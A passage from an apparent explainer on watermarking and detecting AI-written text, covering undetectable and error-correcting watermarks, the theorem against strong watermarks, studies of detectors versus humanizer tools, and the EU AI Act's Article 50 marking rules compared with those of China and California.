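The distortion-free watermarks described earlier leave the probabilities of a single response unchanged, but repeated responses may reveal a pattern. In 2023, Christ, Gunn and Zamir constructed a watermark with a stronger guarantee, which they called undetectability. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish marked output from ordinary output, even after many requests. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) adapts this definition to watermarks that anyone can check. Undetectability also protects quality, because outsiders could detect a watermark that made the text noticeably worse.

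Such guarantees depend on problems that cryptographers believe computers cannot solve quickly. The undetectable scheme in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025), for example, relies on the difficulty of learning "noisy parities". The task is to work out a set of secret positions from many random strings of zeros and ones. Each string comes with an answer for whether its digits at those positions add up to an odd or even number, but some of the answers are wrong. This appears to be infeasible when the strings are long. If someone found a fast method, outsiders might be able to detect the watermark.

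Editing can still destroy an undetectable watermark. In 2024, Christ and Gunn addressed this with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a message can be recovered despite some errors. The simplest code repeats every digit three times, so 101 becomes 111000111. The recipient takes the majority in each group of three, which gives the right digit even if one of the three is wrong. A watermark cannot use that code directly, because outsiders might notice the repetition. Christ and Gunn designed codes that look random to anyone without the key and still tolerate a fixed share of errors.

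A text can carry such a code through the model's word choices. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking*, the software generates text in blocks of tokens, choosing each block so that its hash equals the next digit of the code. Changing a word may corrupt a digit, but the detector can still recognise the code if enough digits survive. If a text carries 1,000 digits and the code tolerates errors in 20% of them, the mark is guaranteed to survive up to 200 errors. Passages where the model had no real choice of words would account for some of those errors before anyone edited the text.

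### The theorem against strong watermarks

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, "strong" watermarks are impossible, even if the adversary does not know the key or the method. A watermark is strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the text's quality. A "weak" watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes.

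They make two assumptions. First, the adversary can judge whether a text answers the prompt as well as the original did. Second, the adversary can make small random changes that keep the quality at least some of the time, and enough of these changes could lead from any good answer to any other. The adversary repeatedly changes the text and rejects any version worse than the original. This produces a random walk through the good answers. After enough steps, the result is practically a random good answer, unrelated to the original.

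At that point the text does not depend on the key, so the detector can flag it no more often than other unmarked writing. If the false positive rate is *f*, the adversary's chance of success can come close to 1 − *f*, so a lower false positive rate helps the adversary. The simpler version of the theorem guarantees about half that chance, because it makes the second assumption only for answers of roughly typical quality or better. The number of steps depends on how quickly the starting point stops affecting the walk, and it could be very large.

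The adversary is free to change the meaning of the text. A student who wants to hide where an essay came from can use any other essay that would get the same grade, even if it is not a paraphrase.

Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that judging a text is usually no harder than writing it, so the watermarked model could do the judging. They note that the second assumption fails for prompts with only one correct answer, such as a set of equations to solve, because any small change would make the answer worse. But such prompts also leave no room for a watermark. They also argue that better models will favour the adversary. In their example, which was still a thought experiment in 2023, a sufficiently capable model could follow a request with so many arbitrary conditions that only one good answer met them all, which would leave it no freedom to add a watermark.

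In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions. They made up to 1,000 successive changes to texts, then asked language models which of two starting texts each result came from. Across 4,555 tests, the models eventually identified every one correctly, so the changed texts still carried traces of their starting texts. The researchers also suggest that good texts may form separate "islands". A story like *Star Wars* could turn into one like *The Lord of the Rings* only by passing through muddled mixtures of the two, which a strict judge would reject.

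The automatic judges also made mistakes, which could add up over a long series of edits. The best judge had an F1 of 77% on edits that people had rated. On average, the attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases, or about 10% after human reviewers excluded texts that had become worse.

This evidence casts more doubt on the theorem's practical importance than on its conclusion. An essay can lose its watermark but keep traces of its origin, because its subject and structure may remain recognisable after the wording changes. In the same experiments, changing one sentence at a time removed one scheme's watermark in 75% of cases, although the starting texts were still identifiable. After human review, the estimate for that attack was 49%, far above the average. The reviewers were ten volunteers who read at most 20 texts for each combination of attack and watermark. AI judges have probably improved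 since then, because general-purpose models have become much better at other judgments about text.

### How both results can be true

Christ and Gunn's positive result and the theorem against strong watermarks differ in how much the adversary may change the text. An error-correcting watermark has to survive only a fixed share of errors, whereas the random walk has no such limit and may end with a text that shares hardly a word with the original. If a code tolerates 20% errors, an editor who stays below that level fails to remove the watermark, but one who keeps changing the text may eventually succeed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a watermark may be able to resist an adversary who must stay within a certain distance of the original.

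Newer definitions make this distance explicit. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines both robustness and resistance to forgery relative to a chosen rule for when two texts count as close. For instance, a designer could count texts as close if they differ in at most a tenth of their words, and would then have to prove that the watermark survives any such change.

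Requiring a watermark to survive every rewrite that preserves a text's quality leads to a contradiction. *CLUE-MARK* (2024), a paper on image watermarks, proves that no scheme can combine four properties: it recognises its own marks, rarely flags anything else, is undetectable without the key, and survives every change that preserves quality. Suppose two images of equal quality are made with different keys. To survive every such change, the first key's detector would have to accept the second image as an altered version of the first, but to rarely flag anything else, it would have to reject that image.

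Neither theorem settles whether a watermark could survive every faithful paraphrase. A paraphrase may change most of the words, which is more than an error-correcting code is sure to tolerate, but it has to keep the meaning, which the random walk does not. For now, the measured removal rates in the previous section are the best guide. The question matters most for texts with specific content, such as a false statement in a politician's name, because the forger cannot replace it with a different text of equal quality. A student usually can use a different text, and does not need to remove a watermark if an equally capable model without one is available.

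## Who gains as detectors and evaders both improve?

Detectors have become much better at catching people who submit AI text unchanged or rewrite it carelessly. Against people who use the newest humanizers, detectors have gained or lost the lead within months. The previous section's limits don't settle which side will win, because nobody knows how close AI text can come to human writing while remaining useful. The outcome depends largely on how quickly each side adapts and how much that costs.

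### Retraining on rewritten text

Detector makers can respond to humanizers by running text through them and training on the results. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) tested this at Pangram, their employer. They studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools, then trained two versions of a detector, one with text from the better tools and one without.

The detector's training data included humanized human essays, labelled as human, as well as humanized AI essays. Without the human essays, the detector might have learned to recognise the humanizers and flagged anyone who used one. Paraphrasing can also make ordinary detectors flag human writing. When Shill paraphrased human documents, Binoculars' false positive rate rose from 1% to 14%, and another detector's rose to 20%.

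The table shows results on student essays, many by people learning English. The first two columns use each detector's default threshold, and the last uses thresholds that give every detector a 5% false positive rate.

| Detector | Humanized AI essays caught | Human essays wrongly flagged | Humanized AI essays caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's, trained without humanized text | 73.1% | 0.27% | 95.7% |
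| Pangram's, trained with humanized text | 97.5% | 3.4% | 98.3% |
| GPTZero | 34.5% | 1.5% | 60.0% |
| Binoculars | 29.7% | 5.4% | 28.2% |
| RADAR | 79.3% | 51.9% | 5.1% |

At the default threshold, retraining greatly increased detection but also raised false positives more than twelvefold. Suppose all 1,000 students who used AI in the earlier example also used a humanizer. The first detector would correctly flag 731 essays and wrongly flag 24, while the retrained one would correctly flag 975 and wrongly flag 306. The share of flagged students who were innocent would rise from 3% to 24%.

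Most of the apparent gain from retraining came from the detector flagging more text of every kind, human or AI. With the false positive rate held at 5%, retraining cut the share of humanized essays that the detector missed from 4.3% to 1.7%, a much smaller improvement than the apparent gain. Adding text from the worst humanizers to the training data raised the false positive rate at the default threshold to 6%, and the detector caught only slightly more AI text.

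### Attacks that were not in the training data

A detector that withstands one kind of rewriting may still fail elsewhere. In earlier tests, paraphrasing barely affected RADAR, which was trained against a paraphraser. But on these student essays, it wrongly flagged more than half of the human writing at its default threshold. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught only 3% of the AI essays that had not been humanized.

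The retrained Pangram detector did better against a new attack. Masrour and colleagues trained their own humanizer on examples that had evaded the detector, then used it on 2,000 AI essays. The detector still caught 93.2% at its default threshold. But they tested only one round, and a persistent adversary could collect the essays that escaped and train again.

Running the same attack on older and newer detectors shows more clearly how much detectors have improved. Dhingra and Pruthi tested two versions of Pangram on the same 400 texts, which an agent had composed largely from base-model output. Version 3.3.2, from May 2026, labelled 3% of them as AI and 8% as mixed. Version 4, released later that year, labelled 19% as AI and 17% as mixed. Both versions labelled just over three quarters of the agent's ordinary writing as AI, so the improvement was specific to evasive text. Version 4 still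 missed most of the evasive texts, and many of those it detected were health answers, in which the agent had written more of the text itself.

*IdeaLens* (2026) compared detectors on seven sets of AI texts before and after humanizing or other adversarial rewriting. On average, Pangram 4's detection rate fell by 4.9 percentage points, while the rate for EditLens-3B, which shares its design with Pangram's version 3 series, fell by 42.6 points. Pangram 4 still caught 94.9% of the texts in the set made with humanizers. The two detectors may differ in size and training as well as age, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retraining.

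### Successive versions of one detector

Pangram's announcements suggest that a detector's lead over humanizers doesn't last. In January 2025, *Pangram can now detect AI humanizers* (Masrour, 2025) announced a model that caught over 90% of high-quality humanized text. That August, Pangram (2025) reported detection rates above 90% for each of 20 tools. In February 2026, *Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai, 2026) reported that the new version caught four times as many humanized texts as version 3.1 on an internal test. In May, Pangram said version 3.3 caught twice as many as 3.2.

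These improvements imply low starting points. If version 3.2 caught four times as many texts as version 3.1, then 3.1 caught at most 25% of that test set. If 3.3 caught twice as many as 3.2, then 3.2 caught at most half of the set used in May. Pangram had reported catching more than 90% the previous summer, so the later tests must have been much harder. They may have used newer humanizers, or texts chosen because earlier versions missed them.

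An outside test supports the same conclusion. In August 2025, Pangram tested its detector on 20 humanizers, including one that Karr and colleagues later used, and caught 90.3% of that humanizer's output. In 2026, Karr and colleagues used a later version of it on scientific abstracts, and Pangram 3.2 caught less than 4%. The subject matter differed, so this is not a clean comparison over time, but such a large drop suggests that the humanizer had improved too.

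Pangram and GPTZero also agreed much less about which abstracts looked AI-written once the abstracts had been humanized. On the recent abstracts, the correlation between their scores fell from 0.74 to 0.19. A university that uses a second detector to confirm the first will therefore get less help from it when students use humanizers.

Retraining can also cause new errors. When Pangram released version 3.3, it noticed a slight rise in false positives on human text that had been through Google Translate, although its overall false positive rate had fallen.

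### The evader's advantages

An evader can often test a text before submitting it, while the detector's maker has to prepare for attacks it has not seen. Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* describes an audit of Pangram. The auditor found a weakness during preliminary testing and built 588 AI texts to exploit it, and Pangram labelled 86% of them human. That rate is therefore a poor guide to how well Pangram detects ordinary AI writing, but the audit took only a few days and shows how much one person with access to a detector can learn in that time.

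Humanizer makers can learn from public results. According to *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), monthly leaderboards run 11 to 14 humanizers on the same texts and publish the outputs with scores from several commercial detectors. Detector makers can study the same outputs, but a humanizer's customers benefit as soon as it improves.

Detectors also have to avoid accusing innocent people, which makes it easier to evade them with small changes to AI text. In the earlier model, human and AI scores are 4 standard deviations apart. If a rewrite reduces the gap to 3, detection falls from 95% to 75% at a 1% false positive rate. At a 0.02% rate, close to what the best commercial detectors now report, it falls from 68% to 29%. Pangram says it has internal models that catch humanized text almost perfectly, but it does not release them because they wrongly flag more human writing.

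### What evasion costs

Evasion takes money and effort and often makes the text worse. Masrour and colleagues had GPT-4o compare passages before and after humanizing. It judged the humanized version more fluent 26% of the time for the best group of tools, 15% for the middle group and 3% for the worst. Pangram later reported that its detector was more likely to catch a humanizer's output when that output was more readable. On that evidence, a student would often have to sacrifice fluency to avoid detection.

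The agent method weakens this trade-off by spending more on each text. Dhingra and Pruthi found that evasion multiplied the cost per query by 8 to 15 for document-based answers and precise instructions, and by 25 to 30 for stories and health answers. In the setting that evaded detection best, a health answer cost $3.60 instead of 13 cents. These prices exclude the computer needed to run the base model.

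The extra cost matters far more to a propaganda operation than to a student. Averaged over the four tasks, the agent's ordinary answers cost about 10 cents each and the evasive ones $1.82. At those rates, a million ordinary texts would cost roughly $95,000 and a million evasive ones $1.8 million. A student with one important essay could easily pay $1.82. Dhingra and Pruthi point out that heavy users often have subscriptions, so they would use up their allowance faster rather than pay these prices. Dhingra and Pruthi also found a cheaper variant that evaded Pangram equally well but without the same protection against watermark detection.

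Developing a new evasion tool can also cost little per potential user. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a family of paraphrasers using about 300 hours of GPU time and $200 of paid model use, not counting detector fees.

### Checking old text again

An evader can adapt a text only until it is submitted or published, but detectors can keep improving after that. For example, Pangram 4 caught some of the 400 agent-written texts that the version from a few months earlier had missed. A journal could run a new detector on its whole archive and find papers that had passed the first time. A detector maker can also subscribe to an old humanizer and train on its output long after customers have stopped using the tool.

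Later detection deters people only if it still has consequences. A researcher may worry about a paper being exposed in five years, but by then a seller who posts fake reviews will have made the sales, and a propaganda post will have reached its readers.

Rechecking also gives honest writers more chances to be wrongly flagged. Suppose the university runs five successive detectors on its 9,000 honest essays, each with a 0.02% false positive rate and independent errors. If it investigates every essay that any version flags, it will investigate about nine honest students, compared with about two with a single detector. It can avoid this by replacing earlier results with the newest one.

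### How many people go to the trouble

Most of the evasion described so far takes more effort than asking a chatbot for an essay. In Epoch AI's test, commercial detectors caught almost all text from basic prompts. In *Detecting the Machine*, ChatGPT answers even became easier to detect after a small assistant model lightly rewrote them to sound more human, apparently because the second model added its own patterns.

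Humanizers make stronger evasion available to casual users, so how widely they are used matters more than the best laboratory result. The evidence on this is mostly indirect. Masrour and colleagues found in January 2025 that two of the four most popular writing tools in OpenAI's store for customised chatbots were humanizers. That ranking does not show how many students use humanizers or whether they use them to cheat.

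A detector's overall performance is an average across plain and humanized AI essays, so it depends on how many AI users also use a humanizer. Suppose a detector catches 97% of plain AI essays and 4% of humanized ones. If one in five students who use AI also uses a humanizer, the detector catches 78% of all the AI essays. If nine in ten do, it catches 13%.

### Measuring a whole collection

Researchers can estimate how much of a collection is AI-written even when they cannot judge single texts reliably. If *p* is the AI share, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of texts that the detector flags is

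*r* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

For instance, suppose a poor detector catches 30% of AI texts, wrongly flags 10% of human ones, and flags 14% of a collection of 10,000 texts. The formula gives an AI share of 20%, with a sampling error of only 3 or 4 percentage points. Yet 57% of the flagged texts are human-written, so nobody could fairly accuse an author because of a flag alone.

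The scientific abstracts that Karr and colleagues collected provide a real example. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the 336 abstracts from 2023–25 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Neither flagged any of the older abstracts, so *f* is close to zero. On AI rewrites of the recent abstracts, Pangram's detection rate was 86.5% and GPTZero's was 61.6%. The corrected AI shares are therefore 0.149/0.865, or 17%, and 0.089/0.616, or 14%. The correction reduces the gap between the two detectors from 6 percentage points to about 3, which is well within the sampling error.

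The estimated share of AI-worded abstracts depends on how scientists used AI. The detection rates above come from an equal mix of three kinds of AI rewriting. If every AI-worded abstract had been a human abstract that a model revised, the estimates would be 19% from Pangram and 18% from GPTZero. If models had written them all from the full articles, the estimates would be 15% and 10%. The closer agreement in the first case may hint that revision was more common, but with only about 50 and 30 flagged abstracts, it could easily be chance. The estimates measure AI wording, which many journals allow, and don't show who did the research.

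Humanizers bias such estimates downward, because they lower the detection rate *d* without the researchers knowing. Pangram caught 3.4% of the AI rewrites of recent abstracts after they had been humanized. If half of the AI-worded abstracts had been humanized, Pangram's true detection rate would be 45%, and its 14.9% flag rate would imply an AI share of 33% instead of 17%. Human writers who imitate AI style would bias the estimates upward. If Pangram now wrongly flagged 5% of human abstracts and nobody used humanizers, the AI share would be 12%.

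These biases make trends especially hard to interpret. As in the university example, the number of flagged texts can fall because more people disguise their AI use. A new detector version can also cause a sudden rise even if AI use hasn't changed. Researchers can avoid this sudden rise by running one version on every year's texts, though its detection rate may still vary with the AI models writers used each year.

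Some researchers count words or other markers that became more common after ChatGPT. Karr and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kobak and colleagues that did this for biomedical publications. If a word appeared in 1% of abstracts before ChatGPT and appears in 4% now, and nothing else changed, AI accounts for its presence in at least 3% of abstracts. This method works only while models keep overusing those markers. Gruber (2026) quotes a comparison in which ChatGPT, after recent updates, used fewer em-dashes than any other writer, human or machine. Only Claude still used more than people did. Someone tracking AI use by counting em-dashes could have concluded that AI use was falling.

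### Is detection losing?

Karr and colleagues argue that detection is already failing universities, because detectors flag students who openly use AI to polish their work and miss those who use a humanizer. Xu and colleagues think current detectors mainly recognise traces of post-training rather than machine generation itself, so text from base models would remain hard to detect. Dhingra and Pruthi are more pessimistic about watermarks than about style detectors, because an evader can always use text from a model that has no watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that better models will come closer to human writing, which would also favour evaders.

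Pangram holds the opposite view and has a commercial interest in it, but some independent evidence supports the company. Jabarian and Imas, whom Pangram quotes, found in 2025 that Pangram's detector caught nearly 100% of longer passages after humanizing, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most cases. *IdeaLens* suggests that detectors could also adapt by looking for AI-generated ideas, which a humanizer usually leaves in place. Its detector lost only 6.4 points of detection after rewriting, and it flagged one of 10,000 web pages from 2019.

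When a teacher must grade a single essay this week, the evidence suggests that a student has the advantage if they pay for an up-to-date humanizer and accept some damage to the text. Detection is more likely to succeed when evaders need to produce text cheaply in bulk, or when someone can check an archive later. Most casual users will still be caught unless humanizers become a routine part of using AI.

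Who gains in the longer term depends a lot on whether detectors can learn to recognise base-model text without flagging more human writing. Masrour and colleagues left base-model text out of their training data because it was low-quality and rarely used, but an agent can now turn it into good prose. Training detectors on it may be difficult because base models are built to match human writing.

Changes in how companies train and release models could help detectors. Dhingra and Pruthi note that leading developers now rarely release base models, and that newer base models are trained on more AI-generated text. Pangram 4 flagged 11 of 30 samples from one such newer model, compared with 7 and 8 from two others of similar size. That difference is too small to prove much, but if the pattern holds, evaders will increasingly depend on older base models.

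## What can the law require when marks on text can be removed?

The law can require AI companies to mark the text their models write and to provide a way of checking for the mark. The European Union has required both since August 2026. But no law can ensure that the mark is still there when someone reads the text, because a thorough paraphrase often removes it. The EU's AI Act requires marks to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", so how robust they must be depends on how regulators interpret that phrase.

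### Two duties under Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act gives one duty to companies that offer AI systems and another to organisations that publish AI text. Companies that offer an AI system in the EU under their own name are "providers", wherever they are based. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form and make the content detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (able to work across different companies' systems). The Act allows for cost, the state of the art and the limitations of each type of content.

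Article 50(4) applies to "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system professionally. If they publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, they must disclose that AI was involved. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, gives politics, public health and consumer safety as examples of such matters. Stricter rules apply to deepfakes, but the Act's definition covers only images, audio and video.

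A student who hands in an AI-written essay has no duty to label it under Article 50(4), because the student has not published it to inform the public. A seller who posts fake product reviews probably has no duty to label them either, although consumer law may forbid the reviews. An organisation that runs propaganda accounts must label AI-written political posts aimed at people in the EU, even if it is based elsewhere. But it is unlikely to comply, and regulators may be unable to identify it.

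Social media companies have no duty under Article 50 to label what their users post. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a platform that only hosts other people's content is not a deployer. They encourage platforms to preserve marks but do not require it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

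### Editing and human review

Providers do not have to mark text when their system only assists with standard editing, or does not substantially change the user's input or its meaning. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, the Commission applies this exception to grammar correction, spellchecking and minor polishing, but not to summaries or to rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. The Commission gives examples but no measurable limit, such as a maximum share of changed words.

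The exception allows companies to leave edited text unmarked but does not require it. A company that watermarks everything its model writes will also mark the model's grammar corrections, though an essay with only 20 corrected words would contain too little of the mark to detect. The Commission also excludes source code from the marking duty, which makes little difference because watermarks are weak in code.

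Publishers have a broader exception. They need no label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, so checking only the spelling does not count. A newspaper could therefore publish an entirely model-written article without a label if an editor had checked the facts and the newspaper took legal responsibility for it.

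This exception makes sense if the main danger is text that nobody has checked. But it means readers cannot assume an unlabelled article is human-written, even if every publisher obeys the law.

### Dates and penalties

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, introduced this grace period, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Nobody has to go back and label content generated before 2 August.

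Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. National authorities handle most enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible when one company provides both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act does not specify which kind of mark to use. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) sets out more detailed rules. Signing the Code is voluntary and does not prove that a company complies with the Act. Companies that do not sign must still comply and show it in some other way.

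By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI were not on the list.

Signatories must mark images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs with both digitally signed metadata and a watermark. For plain text, such as a chatbot's answer on a web page, a watermark is enough, because Bontcheva and colleagues consider plain text unable to carry metadata. If a model exports a report as a Word file, the file should carry both marks, but copying the words into an email would leave only the watermark.

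Signatories must watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Shorter text is exempt, including many product reviews and social media posts. Bontcheva and colleagues chose this limit because, although detection is more reliable in very long texts, current methods reach "at least a basic level of reliability" at 200 tokens. However, OpenAI's detector misses about one in five psychology passages of that length, as noted earlier.

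Detection tools must normally be free and open to anyone who might see the content. For watermarks in plain text, however, companies may restrict access to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and educational organisations, because the results could mislead other people. An accused student may therefore be unable to use the tool. Companies must also provide detection results on request in a signed file, with a timestamp and a hash that identifies the exact text tested. This might help the student, who could confirm which version the university checked if it kept the file.

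Storing a model's output and searching it later is optional because of concerns about privacy, security and cost. In the tests described earlier, though, this method found heavily paraphrased answers much more often than a watermark did. Signatories cannot rely on it alone, and they must let users control what is stored and for how long. A student who planned to hand in a model's essay could presumably refuse to have it stored.

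The Code also leaves stylometric detection optional. It is a form of what Bontcheva and colleagues call forensic detection, which covers any method that needs no mark. They describe such methods as "not deemed mature enough" for the Act's requirements. That judgement covers all media. It looks too harsh for unaltered English prose, since the best commercial detectors wrongly flag almost no human writing and miss only a few percent of AI texts. It is easier to defend for humanized text, though watermarks often fail after rewriting too. However accurate a style detector is, it doesn't mark text, as Article 50(2) requires companies to do.

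### What a mark on text has to survive

Measure 3.3 of the Code lists ordinary changes that marks should withstand. It covers all media, but these apply to text:

- replacing words with other words
- replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets
- inserting or deleting characters
- paraphrasing
- translating the text into another language and back
- changing the file format
- printing and scanning the text, or taking a screenshot of it

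A text watermark should survive some of these changes easily. Printing and scanning leave the words in place, so the detector still finds mostly the same tokens. Lookalike letters change the tokens, but a detector can convert the letters back before testing. Paraphrasing and translation are much harder to withstand because they replace the words that carry the mark. In the ETH Zurich tests described earlier, a single paraphrase removed SynthID-Text's watermark in more than 90% of attempts.

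If regulators applied this list literally, Google's and Anthropic's text watermarks would probably fail. But Measure 3.3 requires only what is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. It sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate. Until common benchmarks exist, each company tests its own system by its own methods, and authorities can ask to see the documentation. A regulator could accept a watermark that usually disappears when the text is paraphrased if no practical alternative did better.

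Signatories must also test their marks against deliberate removal, copying and modification. One aim is to tell whether someone has altered marked content to misrepresent where it came from. For text, this aim conflicts with making watermarks that survive paraphrasing, because a watermark that survives rewording also survives the deletion of one "not". A digital signature would reveal the deletion, but it would also stop matching if someone corrected a typo.

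### Five methods judged against the Act

This conflict is central to *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the Commission completed in January. Puccetti judged five methods on the Act's four requirements and on accessibility, meaning how easily people can use and understand the results. The methods are watermarks, signed metadata, stored output, stylometric detection and structural marking. Structural marking changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that its text carries a pattern even without special software.

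No method met every requirement. The table shows Puccetti's ratings on four of the properties the study considered.

| Method | Accuracy | Resists editing | Difficulty of copying the mark or signal | Works across companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Very high | Moderately | High, but possible in part | If companies share private information |
| Signed metadata | Near-perfect | No | Impossible without the signing key | If companies agree on a format |
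| Stored output | Very high | Strongly | High, but possible in part | Little |
| Stylometric detection | High | Moderately | Lower | If companies share their methods |
| Structural marking | High | Moderately | Lower | Little |

Metadata is near-perfectly accurate only while it is still attached. Some early systems hide a signed record in plain text using invisible characters, but simple text processing removes it. Combining a watermark with signed metadata helps because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. But Puccetti points out that someone could delete the metadata and then alter the text, and the surviving watermark would attribute the altered version to the company.

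The ratings are one expert's reading of published research. Puccetti ran no new tests, and the ratings predate most of the 2026 results on commercial detectors. Puccetti is more optimistic about the law than the table might suggest, and concludes that providers can comply by combining methods, as long as regulators settle what "technically feasible" means for text.

### Making the detectors work together

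A university checking an essay does not know which company's model might have written it. Puccetti proposes a central service, run by a trusted authority, that would forward a text to every participating company's detector. Participants in a Commission workshop thought this might demand too much of companies, so Puccetti also describes a version with several smaller services.

Signatories to the Code must make their detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a standard way of forwarding texts to one another's detectors, build a shared detector, add a publicly readable "signpost" that shows which detector to use, or use another method that works equally well.

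Checking a text with more detectors produces more false positives. Suppose 20 companies each run a detector with a 1% false positive rate, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one flags a human-written essay is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If the university in the earlier example used all 20, it would wrongly flag about 1,640 of its 9,000 honest essays. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.05%, and would miss more marked text. A signpost would reduce the number of detectors to run, but in plain text it would have to be another pattern in the words, which rewriting could also remove.

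### How China and California differ

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, explicitly cover text. Services that generate text must add a visible notice to it or display one beside it. They must also record the AI origin in the metadata of the files they produce. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. A company may provide text without the visible notice to users who ask for it, but the company must explain that those users have a duty to label the text, and it must keep records for at least six months.

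California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, does not require marks on text. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that write text, but its marking and detection duties apply only to images, video and audio. Systems with a million or fewer monthly users are exempt from these duties.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies mark AI text? | Yes, in machine-readable form | Yes, visibly and in file metadata | No |
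| Must people who publish AI text disclose it? | Only professional users, on matters of public interest, without editorial review | Yes, when posting it online | No |
| Must platforms label AI text? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the law forbid removing marks from text? | Article 50 does not | Yes, if done maliciously | No |

The Chinese measures cover more of the people who handle a text after a model writes it. They also forbid offering tools for maliciously removing labels. But a visible notice is even easier to delete than a watermark, and pasting text into a post does not carry over the file's metadata.

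China's rules could also lead platforms to label human writing as AI-generated. If a platform finds no metadata and the user has not declared AI use, it must still label the post as suspected AI content when it detects other traces of AI generation. At a 1% false positive rate, a platform that checked a million human-written posts would wrongly label 10,000 of them. The EU avoids such errors by putting no such duty on platforms, but unmarked AI text then reaches readers without a label.

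### Whom the marking rules reach

The EU's marking duty works best for people who use a major company's chatbot and leave the text largely as it is. The company adds the mark, and most of these users have no reason to remove it. They probably include most students and office workers who use AI.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and leave the watermark out, so the rules hardly reach people who do this. The AI Act does not exempt open-source systems from Article 50, but the duty to mark applies to providers of AI systems. Companies that publish only a model may sign the Code voluntarily. A business that builds a chatbot from such a model and offers it in the EU must mark the chatbot's text, but someone who runs the same model at home for private use probably does not have to.

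Puccetti recommends structural marking for open-weight models because the mark is in the weights. In one method, developers include watermarked text in the training data, and the model learns to reproduce the pattern. Marking 5% of the data was enough for a statistically significant result in one study, and 1% was enough in another. The resulting signal is weaker than an ordinary watermark, so detection needs longer texts. Further training can also remove it, though that takes powerful hardware. Structural marking could help detect text from models that people download and use unchanged, but not from models already released without a mark.

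Article 50 also does not stop a student from paraphrasing a marked essay. Signatories must forbid users to tamper with metadata, but this has no effect on plain text that carries only a watermark. For open-source models, a notice in the documentation is enough. Signatories also promise not to sell or promote tools for getting around marks, but companies that sell such tools are unlikely to sign.

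However, the Act itself may apply to humanizers, since one that uses AI to rewrite text is an AI system that generates text. If its changes go beyond minor polishing, its provider would have to mark the output, which would defeat the purpose of the product. The provider could argue that the tool preserves the meaning and so falls under the exception for text that the system does not substantially alter. Regulators have a better chance of settling this with a few companies that sell humanizers in the EU than of policing every person who uses one.

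### Is marking still worth requiring?

The best argument for marking AI text is that most of it comes from people who are not trying to hide its origin. A watermark that a determined person can remove may still identify large amounts of AI text without relying on writing style. Marks can also help researchers estimate how much of a website or archive came from a particular model.

Puccetti estimates that marking text also costs little compared with generating it, and that readers do not notice the effect. Companies may still hesitate to act alone, since customers who dislike watermarks can move to a competitor. A rule that applies to all of them reduces that risk. The EU's rule has already led Anthropic to mark its text and OpenAI to announce that it would.

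The main argument against marking is that it could make people trust unmarked text too much. Suppose that of 1,000 political posts, 600 are by people, 360 are by ordinary AI users and 40 are by a propaganda operation that avoids marks. If the marks identified every ordinary AI post, 640 posts would remain unmarked, and about 6% of those would be propaganda, compared with 4% of all posts. Readers who took a missing mark as a sign of honesty would be more exposed to deception than before.

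This is a weak reason to abandon marking, though it does justify explaining negative results carefully. Most readers cannot check plain text for a watermark because companies restrict access to the detectors. Experts who can check should know that a missing mark proves little. The risk of misreading a missing mark is greater with visible labels. Readers who get used to seeing labels may assume that an unlabelled article was written by a person, when it may be a model's work that an editor reviewed.

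A label can also make people distrust accurate text. Bontcheva and colleagues state that labels are meant to show whether AI was involved, not whether the content is trustworthy, but readers may not make that distinction. A health agency's checked leaflet could lose credibility because of an "AI" label, while a false leaflet written by a person would carry no label. The exception for human review reduces this problem, because the agency would not have to label a leaflet that its experts had reviewed and that it took responsibility for.

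### Proving where a text came from

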